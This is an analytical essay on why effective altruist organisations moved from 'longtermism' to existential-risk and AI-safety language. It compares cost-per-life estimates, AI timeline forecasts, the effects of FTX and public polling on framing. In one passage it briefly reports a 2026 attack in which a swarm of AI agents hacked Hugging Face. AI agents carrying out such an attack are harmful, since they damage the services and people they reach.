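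Ord disagreed in a reply on the EA Forum. He argued that believing people matter equally whenever they live doesn't require unlimited sacrifice, just as believing they matter equally wherever they were born doesn't. A moral theory can be impartial about time and still limit what a state may demand of its citizens. He also argued that some reasons to fear extinction don't involve adding up future lives. Someone might feel a duty not to let their generation break a chain ten thousand generations long, and Ord would call that person a longtermist too. He also pointed to his own modest advice in *The Precipice* to raise spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, so that the world spends more on them than on ice cream, and perhaps eventually to 1% of world output.

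Thornley accepted that some longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but objected that they give a government no way to decide how much risk a billion dollars must remove before a project is worth funding. He also corrected Ord's comparison of the 1% target to the $400 billion package. The package is about 2% of one year's American GDP, but it lasts ten years, so Ord's target is about five times as large, relative to the economy, as the spending that Shulman and Thornley recommend.

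Ord is right that longtermists can stop short of extreme demands, and *The Precipice* does. But they stop because of respect for consent, limits on what a state may impose, or a sense of what voters will tolerate, not because of the size of the future. Cost-benefit analysis gives a finance ministry a more definite answer than longtermism does about whether to spend 0.2% of GDP or 1%, even though that answer depends on a guess about how much the spending achieves.

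Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would remove almost as much existential risk as a strongly longtermist one. The best measures for both are largely the same, and once a government has paid for those, further measures add less. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and infecting more than a thousand people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection halves the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but the second one adopted removes only a quarter of a point because the first has already halved the risk.

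The example works well for pandemics, where there are several layers of defence, but it is less clear that it applies to AI safety. If the risk depends on solving one hard scientific problem, the final spending needed to solve it could achieve more than all the spending before it.

The clearest exception is a refuge, a shelter stocked and staffed so that a few people can survive a disaster and rebuild. A refuge does almost nothing for the average person alive today, who would die outside it, but it might turn an existential catastrophe into a recoverable one. Shulman and Thornley call such projects "pure longtermist goods". They would let governments fund these goods only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them, as with any other moral commitment. American regulators have similarly counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans were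 willing to give an average of $5 a year, refuges could receive $1.65 billion a year.

Under this proposal, longtermism still influences policy, but as a preference that some voters have, so longtermists who want more spending must persuade more voters. They would follow this rule in private as well as in public, and would not lobby for extra spending that their fellow citizens don't support.

### What a donor should choose

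A private donor has no duty to favour Americans, so the comparison is much less favourable to AI safety. In a brief calculation, Alexander valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at about 7,000 lives, and estimated that saving that many people through GiveWell's charities would cost about $30 million. He thought that $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million.

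The forecaster Eli Lifland was less sure. Longtermists were then discussing a fund that would aim to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each 0.01-point cut in existential risk. Alexander's price works out at $3 billion for the same cut, only three times the top of that range, and nobody can estimate these things to within a factor of three. Lifland suspected that people were reaching a convenient conclusion, since they recommended the same work whether or not future people counted, and he set out to check it with a formula:

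cost per life saved = money spent ÷ (people alive × cut in the chance that they all die)

For AI he used an old estimate from the careers charity 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed that the spending would last 30 years, took Ord's 10% for the risk, and read "1%" as a hundredth of that risk, which is 0.1 percentage points:

$3,000,000,000 ÷ (8,000,000,000 × 0.001) = $375

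His other results, all for people alive today, were these:

| Cause | Cost per human life saved, or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Existential risk in general (the proposed fund) | $125–$1,250 |
| AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

AI safety comes out twelve times as cost-effective as global health, which could support Alexander and Nanda's position. But Lifland thought this lead was too small to settle the question, because most of the figures could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. He concluded that people who wanted to put existential risk far ahead of other causes probably needed to care about future generations.

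Some of the figures are weaker than they look. The study behind the biological estimate implies a cost of more than $100,000 per life saved. The study describes its estimate as conservative, and Lifland used about a hundredth of that sum, the optimistic end of what he considered reasonable. The first row is the price a fund hoped to pay, and a critic pointed out that this doesn't show that any projects are available at that price. Some of the projects such a fund would support would also help civilisation recover after a catastrophe but save few of the people alive at the time.

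Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought that donors might need to value future people to prefer AI safety to bednets, though perhaps not to justify government spending on it. Moskovitz, the organisation's main funder, remarked that being "merely 4-20X better" without counting future people was hardly a strong argument against the work. Muehlhauser agreed that AI came out ahead on Lifland's numbers, but he believed that the grants actually available reduced the risk by much less than 80,000 Hours had estimated. According to Lifland, Alexander Berger, another grantmaker, had similar doubts.

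After *Essays on Longtermism* came out, Thornley commented on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, an EA Forum post which argues that hardly any decisions about existential risk depend on longtermism. He wrote that saving a living person would cost about $9,000 by the more optimistic of his and Shulman's calculations. The same money would save about two people from malaria or reduce the suffering of about 12.6 million shrimp. He concluded that a donor who gives future people no weight should choose global health or animal welfare.

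A critic called this clearly wrong. If a new Manhattan Project, costing $26 billion in today's money, lowered the risk by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the eight billion people alive today in expectation. That is $325 per life, far less than it costs any charity GiveWell recommends to save one.

Almost the whole gap comes from the assumed cost of reducing risk. Thornley's $9,000 per expected life saved comes from spending $400 billion to cut risk by 0.5 percentage points for nine billion people. That is $800 billion per percentage point, while his critic assumes $26 billion. Thornley's figure is for a package made up mostly of pandemic measures, so it is weak evidence about AI research. The critic's figure is for AI, but its only basis is the thought that a Manhattan Project should achieve at least that much.

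A 2026 website that ranks rich donors by the lives their gifts save uses a still lower estimate, about $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk through AI safety. That comes to about $150 per expected life saved, counting only people alive today. The site's creator got most of its estimates from language models drawing on earlier work by effective altruists, and describes them as very approximate.

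The table puts these estimates on the same scale, along with Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of what $1 billion could achieve, here counting only people alive today.

| Estimate | Assumed price of a one-point cut in risk | Cost per living person saved |
|---|---|---|
| Donor-ranking website | $12 billion | $150 |
| Thornley's critic | $26 billion | $325 |
| Lifland | $30 billion | $375 |
| Thornley (mostly pandemic measures) | $800 billion | about $9,000 |
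| Greaves and MacAskill | $1 trillion | $12,500 |

Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an average of 80 million people alive today. GiveWell's charities could save as many for about $360 billion, so for a donor who counts only the living, AI safety beats bednets if it can achieve that cut for less. The equivalent limit for the US government is about $6.5 trillion on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures. Every cost estimate in the table is well below the government's limit, but only some are below the donor's.

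*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an older and more pessimistic paper, assumes that spending $1 billion every year for a century would lower existential risk only from 1% to 0.99%. It estimates an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, which would fail the donor's test badly. Bednets cost in the low hundreds of dollars per year of life saved, because a child saved from malaria may live for decades. But $9,200 is still well below the $50,000 threshold that analysts often use in American medicine.

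Nobody has measured how much it costs to lower the risk by one percentage point, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Thornley conceded to another commenter that any such calculation must be "a little vibes-based", because there is little evidence about how much a given project lowers the risk. In 2026, a university student tried to estimate the value of a career in AI safety. The only figure the student could find for the effect of research was a rule of thumb that each doubling of the total effort removes perhaps 5% of the risk, and the student trusted this number less than any other in the estimate. The student calculated that one new researcher does as much good as giving about $5 million a year to GiveWell's charities, but this counts around 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the figure falls to about $450,000 a year, which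 is still much more than most people could ever give.

The cost per life saved also depends on the size of the risk. Lifland's formula gives $1,250 if Ord's 10% is replaced with the tournament specialists' 3%, and about $9,900 with the superforecasters' 0.38%. At $9,900, bednets save about twice as many lives per dollar, even if the research is as effective as 80,000 Hours believed.

**Diminishing returns.** These formulas usually give the average effect of a sum of money, but a donor wants to know what the next dollar will do. One commenter on Lifland's work, who had written about the subject for 80,000 Hours, guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk would do a great deal of good, but that the world would probably spend tens of billions and the returns on a later donation might be 10 to 100 times lower. Applied to Lifland's $375, that gives $3,750 to $37,500 per life,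 and only the very bottom of that range is below $4,500.

Several people in the same discussion preferred a gentler assumption, under which every doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk, so an extra dollar does a tenth as much good once the field has spent ten times as much. Diminishing returns have become a more pressing issue since 2022. Cost-effectiveness studies from around 2021 assumed that AI safety would receive about $3 billion in total, but by 2026 a researcher who had drawn on them thought the world would clearly spend far more. MacAskill expected something like this in 2022, when he replied to Alexander that he doubted longtermists and others really agreed on what to do. He thought any agreement was "a very fragile state of affairs" that could break down as more money arrived, because everyone would support the cheap projects but only people who think more is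 at stake would find the expensive ones worth funding.

Lifland divided by eight billion people, as if a disaster at any time this century would kill everyone alive today. Many of them will have died of other causes by then, as another commenter noted, and the rest will be older and have fewer years to lose. If we make the crude assumption that the danger is equally likely to strike at any point in the next hundred years and that today's people die off steadily over that time, about half of the expected victims have not been born yet, and Lifland's cost per living person doubles to $750. Counting years of life instead of lives would raise it further.

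This objection gets weaker as timelines get shorter. If the danger comes within ten years, nearly everyone it threatens is alive now, which is why Shulman and Thornley can credit 80% of their benefit to living Americans. Short timelines also reduce the value of the alternatives. The student's calculation included the possibility that a child saved from malaria at two dies in an AI disaster at four, and the much likelier one that advanced AI soon ends malaria, so that the child would have lived anyway. Together they cut the value of a donation to global health by about a quarter. (Advanced AI that cures diseases would be a benefit of developing it quickly, too, which a full account of living people's interests has to include.)

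A strict rule that only those now alive matter weakens the case for animal welfare work, the runner-up in Lifland's table, even more. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so when a campaign persuades a company to stop using cages, the hens that benefit have usually not hatched when the donor gives the money. Under this rule, their welfare counts for nothing. Few self-described "near-termists" would accept that. Most of them also care about beings who will soon exist regardless of what anyone does, and if that includes farmed animals, some think factory farming reform is 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as work on existential risk. Extinction would also end factory farming, and a few commenters concluded that, if one weighs animal suffering heavily and ignores the long-term future, extinction might not even be bad.

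Counting only the living also changes how the risks compare with one another. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked in 2022 why the danger that AI "could kill all of us" wasn't a strong enough argument by itself. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, answered that it depends on the alternative. He said a nuclear war might kill one or two billion people and AI eight billion, so AI is only a few times worse unless future generations count. This is why nuclear war is fairly close to AI in Lifland's table, and why Shulman and Thornley expect a government guided by cost-benefit analysis to spend relatively more on nuclear risks than a longtermist would. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%.

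Almost everyone gives the future some weight, however. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* treats a moderate discount on future people's interests as the realistic alternative to longtermism, and suggests that work on existential risk would probably look good under a small discount. The commenter who worried about diminishing returns thought that existential risk would be a donor's top priority only if future generations mattered perhaps 10 to 100 times as much in total as the present one, which is still far less than the trillions of lives in the longtermist argument. On Thornley's $9,000 estimate, a donor would be indifferent between his package and bednets if they also counted only one future generation as large as our own.

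## Was the change caused by FTX, shorter timelines or a wider audience?

Observers usually explain the change in language by reputation, timelines or audience. If organisations were protecting their reputations after FTX, the changes should begin after November 2022 and appear mostly in names and publicity. If shorter timelines caused the change, it should follow forecasts and new AI systems, and people should give the same reasons in private as in public. If organisations wanted a wider audience, the new language should be most common where they were seeking donors, recruits or allies who didn't share their philosophy.

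### The argument came before FTX fell, but most of the new names came after

The best-known calls for a change appeared in early 2022, when FTX was still rich and admired. Nanda (2022) published *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* on 11 February, and Alexander posted *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* on 6 April. Zabel drafted *EA and Longtermism* in July as a memo for people attending a retreat, and published it with light editing a year later (Zabel, 2023). On 26 October 2022 Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give to charity, announced a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, 16 days before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

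So FTX's collapse didn't start the argument, and at least one charity had already put "global catastrophic risks" in a fund's name. But writing an essay takes little effort, while renaming a fund or a team takes agreement from colleagues and donors. Most organisations made such changes only in 2023.

That timing fits the timelines explanation almost as well as the reputation explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy, so anything that happened in 2023 followed both events. Zabel's own team had dropped "Effective Altruism" and "Longtermism" from its title by November 2023, 16 months after her memo, but institutions change slowly enough to explain that delay without the scandal.

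Worries about reputation also predated FTX's collapse. Alexander recommended talking about existential risk partly to forestall attacks on longtermists for neglecting people who are suffering now. MacAskill, replying on the same page as his book was coming out, thought it unclear whether longtermism or existential risk had the better image. He wrote that most press coverage of the book had been positive, and that critics had mainly gone after Elon Musk's endorsement, the movement's links with billionaires, and utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Many people, he added, hated the idea of AI risk and saw it as a preoccupation of tech enthusiasts or a doomsday cult. A few months later the movement's most prominent billionaire was facing fraud charges, which made the criticism of its links with billionaires much more damaging.

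Concern about reputation doesn't fully explain the changes, because some were out of public view and some public uses of longtermism remained. Open Philanthropy rewrote the test its staff used to judge grants, which few outsiders would read. Giving What We Can left the longtermist argument on its renamed page, though it would probably have removed it if it was trying to hide its longtermism. The Long-Term Future Fund kept asking the public for money under that name until 2026. Reputation best explains the case of the Longtermism Fund, which dropped the word from its title without materially changing its grants, and Longview gave no reason for the new name. But a wish to attract more kinds of donor would have led to the same decision.

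### How the forecasts moved

Alexander's figures in 2022 came from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who tried to predict the pace of AI progress from facts about human biology. She gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. The journalist Matthew Yglesias made much the same point as Alexander for a general audience in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, published on Slow Boring. He noted that 2052 was only about 30 years away when Cotra published her estimate, and that people worried about AI feared large risks in the short term.

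Later forecasts gave much shorter timelines, though the estimates did not shorten steadily. Alexander worked with a group of forecasters on a detailed scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has revised its estimates several times since.

| Published | Forecast by | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 |
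| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 the most likely year, but medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | AI that fully automates coding | 3–5 years later than its previous model |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AI that fully automates coding | Median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | 50% before 2029 |
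| November 2026 | All six authors of the update | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines in December 2025, when it introduced a new method. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) explained that the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of the lengthening. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' timelines had become only slightly shorter.

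The big revision came in November. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of this happening so soon. They now think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

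The table's rows measure different things, and the AI Futures Project expects faster progress than many other forecasters. But AI that beats top experts at nearly everything is about as demanding a milestone as Cotra's. The forecast date for roughly even odds of reaching a milestone this demanding has moved from 2052 to the end of 2027.

Shorter timelines make the argument for AI safety depend less on future people, because an earlier disaster would take more years of life from people alive today. Someone who was 30 in 2022 and expects to live to 80 would lose 20 years of life to a disaster in 2052 and 45 to one in 2027. Someone who was 70 in 2022 would probably not live to see 2052.

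Delay also matters to a government that discounts future benefits. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure of $646 billion assumed a wait of ten years for the benefits. If the same benefits arrived after 30 years, at the same 7% discount rate, the sum would be:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07³⁰ = $167 billion

That is less than half of what the package could cost. At a 3% discount rate, the figure would be about $523 billion, and the package would still pass. So if the danger is distant, the case for acting now depends on the discount rate or on concern for later generations.

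Lifland's own work is an example of this shift. In 2022 he suspected that putting existential risk far ahead of other causes required caring about future people. In November 2026 he and his colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier AI development or slow it substantially. They argued that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it.

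However, most of the fall in the table came too late to explain the new names of 2023. The argument didn't require it either, since Alexander thought a median of 2052 was alarming enough. The timelines explanation therefore depends on what people noticed in 2022 and 2023. Zabel listed several developments that had made it easier to talk directly about existential risk than it was ten years earlier. AI outperformed people in many more areas, more credible people were arguing for concern about alignment, and Covid-19 had made engineered pandemics easier to imagine and shown that respected institutions could cope badly. When she published the memo in June 2023, she added a note that progress in AI now seemed a stronger reason than all the others.

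### What polls found after FTX

If the aim was to repair effective altruism's reputation with the general public, there was little to repair, because few Americans seem to have known what it was. A YouGov poll in late 2023 suggested that 22% of Americans had heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked whether people who recognised the phrase knew what it meant. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* puts the true figure at about 3%, or 1% on a stricter test, roughly the same as in May 2022. *Pulse 2024*, a later Rethink Priorities survey, also found no reliable rise in awareness since FTX collapsed.

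"Longtermism" was even more obscure. In *Wave 2 of Pulse*, Jamie E and Moss (2025) surveyed about 5,600 American adults and estimated that 5% would claim to have heard of it. More people, 8%, claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Since so few people knew the word "longtermism", it can't have been much of a liability with voters.

FTX's collapse clearly damaged trust and satisfaction within the effective altruism movement. West (2023) collected the early surveys in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*. In December 2022, around half of the community members who responded said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, its leaders or the community itself, and more than 30% had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leadership. Of the 951 people who rated their satisfaction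 with the community both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% a higher one. Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers (2024) reported that average satisfaction fell further, from 6.99 out of 10 just after the collapse to 6.77 a year later.

The opinions of possible donors, officials and AI researchers could affect an AI safety organisation more than those of random adults or committed effective altruists, but there is little evidence about what these groups think. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* shows that the number of people giving through EA Funds each month, which had grown every year since 2017, was about 10% lower at the start of 2023 than a year earlier and about 20% lower by September. West heard from fundraisers that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about paying for movement-building, while others gave more to fill the gap. West's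 best guess was that fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. If that is right, an organisation working on AI had a practical reason to describe itself by its cause and not mention the movement it came from.

West had also heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, but suspected that they overestimated how much outsiders cared. One commenter thought that opinion might have soured much more among technology workers and machine-learning researchers than among the public. West knew of no plans to survey them.

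Among the few Americans who knew about effective altruism in 2025, 65–70% viewed it favourably. Those who had also heard of FTX rated it more than a point lower on average (4.4 against 5.6 on the stricter test of awareness). But as Jamie E pointed out, this doesn't mean news of FTX turned supporters into critics, because some people may have heard of the movement only through the scandal.

Memories of the scandal are fading. In the same survey, 16% of adults had heard of FTX, three points fewer than the year before. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that engagement with the centre's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025 after falling in 2023 and 2024. If embarrassment were the main reason people avoided longtermist language, some of that language should have returned by now. Instead, the last of the prominent public funds named for the long-term future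 closed in 2026, and its successor is named after AI.

### What the people involved said

Barnes blamed public relations, citing a list of renamings and his impressions from conversations. Zabel and Townsend both disagreed, and Townsend added that arguments in several of the posts Barnes had linked, including Zabel's, had persuaded Giving What We Can. In that case, there is documented evidence that a memo written before FTX's collapse influenced a new name adopted after it.

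People seldom admit to acting for the sake of appearances, so their denials are weaker evidence than the timing of events. Zabel's memo also includes some reputational reasoning. She acknowledged that effective altruism's likeable ideas, such as helping the global poor, made existential risk seem less weird, but she thought effective altruism's public relations advantage had shrunk a lot over the previous year and might be gone.

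An AI safety researcher objected to the term "PR" because it implied that everyone doing the work was a longtermist and that the rest was for show. The researcher, who was not a longtermist, expected more non-longtermists to join and saw the new language as a way of building a real coalition. Another commenter, who worked on surveys at Rethink Priorities, pointed out that nobody had directly tested whether "global catastrophic risks" was received better than longtermism, and that the results of such tests often surprised the organisations that paid for them. Anyone who switched for public relations in 2023 therefore did so without a direct test of whether it would help.

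Statements from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern effective altruism rather than longtermism. In April 2025, when people were arguing about colleagues who called themselves merely "EA adjacent", Nanda (2025) wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he still identified as an effective altruist. He took FTX as a reminder not to do evil things for clever altruistic reasons, but did not think it affected whether people should look for the most effective ways to do good. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that she had always hoped Coefficient Giving would serve other donors, and that it had room to do so as she and Moskovitz approached the rate of giving needed to spend down their fortune. This supports the audience explanation for the funder's latest name, but does little to explain why it dropped "longtermism" years earlier.

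Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, started there as a global health researcher and was somewhat sceptical of its interest in AI risk. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) contrasts that scepticism with a July 2026 attack in which a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds, was one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI called on. A funder that can point to an attack that has already happened has much less need to begin its case for AI safety with future generations.

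The most convincing account combines the explanations. Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2026 that FTX's collapse "accelerated two pre-existing trends". One was professionalisation. Organisations that needed accountants and lobbyists as well as philosophers had good reason to stop expecting recruits to hold unusual beliefs. The other was a growing consensus within the movement that AI mattered more than any other cause. Reardon argued that presenting AI safety as an ordinary professional field had been a worthwhile experiment before the collapse and became "the only lifeboat in a storm" afterwards.

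Apart from the embarrassment it caused, FTX's collapse probably also mattered because anyone hoping for a grant from its Future Fund had had a reason to describe their work in terms of the long-term future. West judged that the loss of the Future Fund's money was by far the collapse's biggest effect on funding. Without the collapse, longtermist language would probably have lasted longer, because a very rich funder would still have been paying for work described that way. But the funder would have been defending that language against forecasts that put the danger closer and closer to the present.

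## Which framing does the public prefer?

Most of the organisations that dropped longtermist language had done so by the end of 2023. In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies comparing the old and new terms. The studies measured how much people like a phrase or an idea, which is a weak kind of support. Someone can like the phrase "AI safety" without believing that AI is dangerous, and someone who believes it is dangerous may never sign a petition or change their vote. Other researchers have since tested how messages affect beliefs, willingness to act and voting, with mixed results.

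### Longtermism came last

The first pilot study asked roughly 1,400 American adults how much they liked movements that devote resources to each of eight causes. Each respondent saw one of two descriptions of each cause, chosen at random. The milder description of AI risk was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The other described preventing threats from advanced AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity".

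People generally liked the stronger descriptions less. The gap was large for factory farming and the welfare of conscious machines, but not apparent for climate change or pandemics. AI risk was in neither group. The stronger description of pandemic work also warned of "the destruction of humanity", so such warnings don't put people off every cause. Rethink Priorities suggested that Covid-19 may have made the pandemic warning sound less alarmist. The AI result is hard to interpret because only the milder description included a remedy.

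In the second study, about 2,100 American adults rated ideas on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". A third saw only names, such as "longtermism" and "global catastrophic risk reduction", a third saw only descriptions, and a third saw both. Many people gave unfamiliar names neutral ratings, but "global catastrophic risk reduction" did well as a name, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". "Longtermism" did particularly badly. Adding a description raised the ratings of most of the others, but longtermism stayed well behind. More respondents chose longtermism as their least favourite item than any other, and fewer chose it as their favourite.

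The description respondents read may have reduced support for longtermism. Rethink Priorities presented longtermism as the view that one of today's main moral priorities is to have a good influence on the long-term future, "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". The description of global catastrophic risk reduction listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology, while the description of longtermism named no danger, put the benefits very far away and didn't mention people. MacAskill's definition is about protecting the interests of future generations, but respondents read only about influencing a period of time. A description that mentioned their descendants might have done better. However, the name was unpopular even among people who saw no description. Rethink Priorities suggested that its meaning may be unclear, or that people may dislike an "ism" because it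 sounds like an ideology.

In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated seven ideas and causes, each presented with a name and a description. The table gives the average ratings that Rethink Priorities quoted for four of them, and its estimate of how many people would rate AI safety above each of the others.

| Item | Average rating (out of 7) | People expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
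| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Effective giving had the second-lowest score of the seven, and Rethink Priorities estimated that around 70% of people would prefer it to longtermism if they had to choose. But longtermism's score of 4.75 was above the midpoint of the scale, so the average respondent was mildly favourable to it. Longtermism also came last when people chose which topic they would most like to learn about, while global catastrophic risk reduction came first and AI safety was close behind. Younger people in both countries liked longtermism more than older people did, though it still did poorly among them.

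Rethink Priorities warned readers not to change their minds much because of these pilots. The samples could detect only fairly large differences, and different descriptions could have produced different results. Most respondents also rated several items side by side, which encourages comparisons that people don't make when they meet a single idea in an advertisement or conversation. Rethink Priorities added that it had tested only names and short descriptions, so some longtermist arguments might still be more popular than arguments about catastrophic risk.

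There may also be relevant evidence that isn't public. Rethink Priorities raised money for the pilots through *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, an appeal on the public fundraising site Manifund, and Open Philanthropy later paid the remaining cost. According to the appeal, more than 80% of the team's projects were private commissions, including tests of advertisements and organisation names. The team's clients included Open Philanthropy and Longview.

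Before publishing its results, Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets on six comparisons, and traders favoured the wrong answer in four. They expected the British to prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction, to prefer effective giving to both AI safety and pandemic preparedness, and to be more interested in learning about pandemics than about AI. Traders were only 62–72% confident, so some errors were likely, but in three of the four they overestimated the appeal of the movement's own brands. They correctly predicted that Americans would like the term "longtermism" less than "existential risk reduction".

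MacAskill had used an earlier Rethink Priorities test to argue for nearly the opposite emphasis. In his 2022 reply to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he wrote that longtermism and existential risk got similarly good reactions from the educated general public, and that longtermism might even do a little better. The three most popular messages in that test were:

- a call to prepare for pandemics and other threats to "humanity's long-term future"
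- a warning that the odds of "your children or grandchildren" facing some such threat are uncomfortably high
- an appeal to ensure a good future for the children of our children's children

None of these messages contained the word "longtermism", and two were about the reader's own descendants. The two sets of results are compatible, because people can care about their great-grandchildren and still be unmoved by an abstract doctrine about the year 3000. In the earlier test, people also preferred "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" to "existential risk" as terms for the danger. That test included no message about AI. When people judged how much governments should prepare for about ten risks, AI came last, though MacAskill didn't think this meant much.

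*Framing EA* (Moss 2025) tested taglines for effective altruism in two experiments, with 1,453 and 1,006 American adults. "Doing good better", the title of MacAskill's first book, received less support than "doing the most good". One critic replied that short-term approval was a poor guide for ideas meant to change how people live, and that "the most good" was a worse goal however popular it was. Moss agreed that accuracy and long-term engagement matter, but argued that popularity is a good reason to choose one tagline over another when both are equally accurate.

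### Do warnings of extinction change what people believe?

Many people agree with a warning about extinction from AI when polled. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, saying that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by Rethink Priorities, reports that 59% of the American public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems, particularly climate change, mattered more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of American voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

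It takes an experiment, rather than polls like these, to show whether the warning changed anyone's mind. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. They tested a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing.

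The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the rise was about 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. Respondents in every group still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

The evidence on distraction was more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after the same allowance. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Together, the experiments give little reason to think that a few headlines about extinction make people care less about bias or unemployment. But they measured opinions straight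 after reading, so they can't show what years of coverage would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments leave open whether such stories affect funding and regulators' attention. A regulator with limited staff can neglect one problem for another even if the public worries about both.

### What people say would make them act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which messages would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

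Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children were a strong second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Dropping longtermism therefore solves only one of the two problems with the original case for AI safety. Alexander's blunt alternative, that AI might kill you and everyone you know, requires no concern for distant generations, but it is still about extinction. To use the most motivating message in this test, an advocate would also have to stop leading with extinction.

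The method exaggerates how decisive that result is. People had to rank messages against one another, so a theme can come last and still persuade many people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower a theme's score. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the score for mental health this way. Several of the people who ran the test were not neutral, since they work for groups that campaign on AI or advise campaigns.

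People may also say a message would prompt them to act and then not act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce less political pressure than its score implies. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, based on an Oxford master's dissertation, reports that in an experiment on 1,200 Americans, both fearful and hopeful appeals about extinction made people say they were more likely to act. Its author warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

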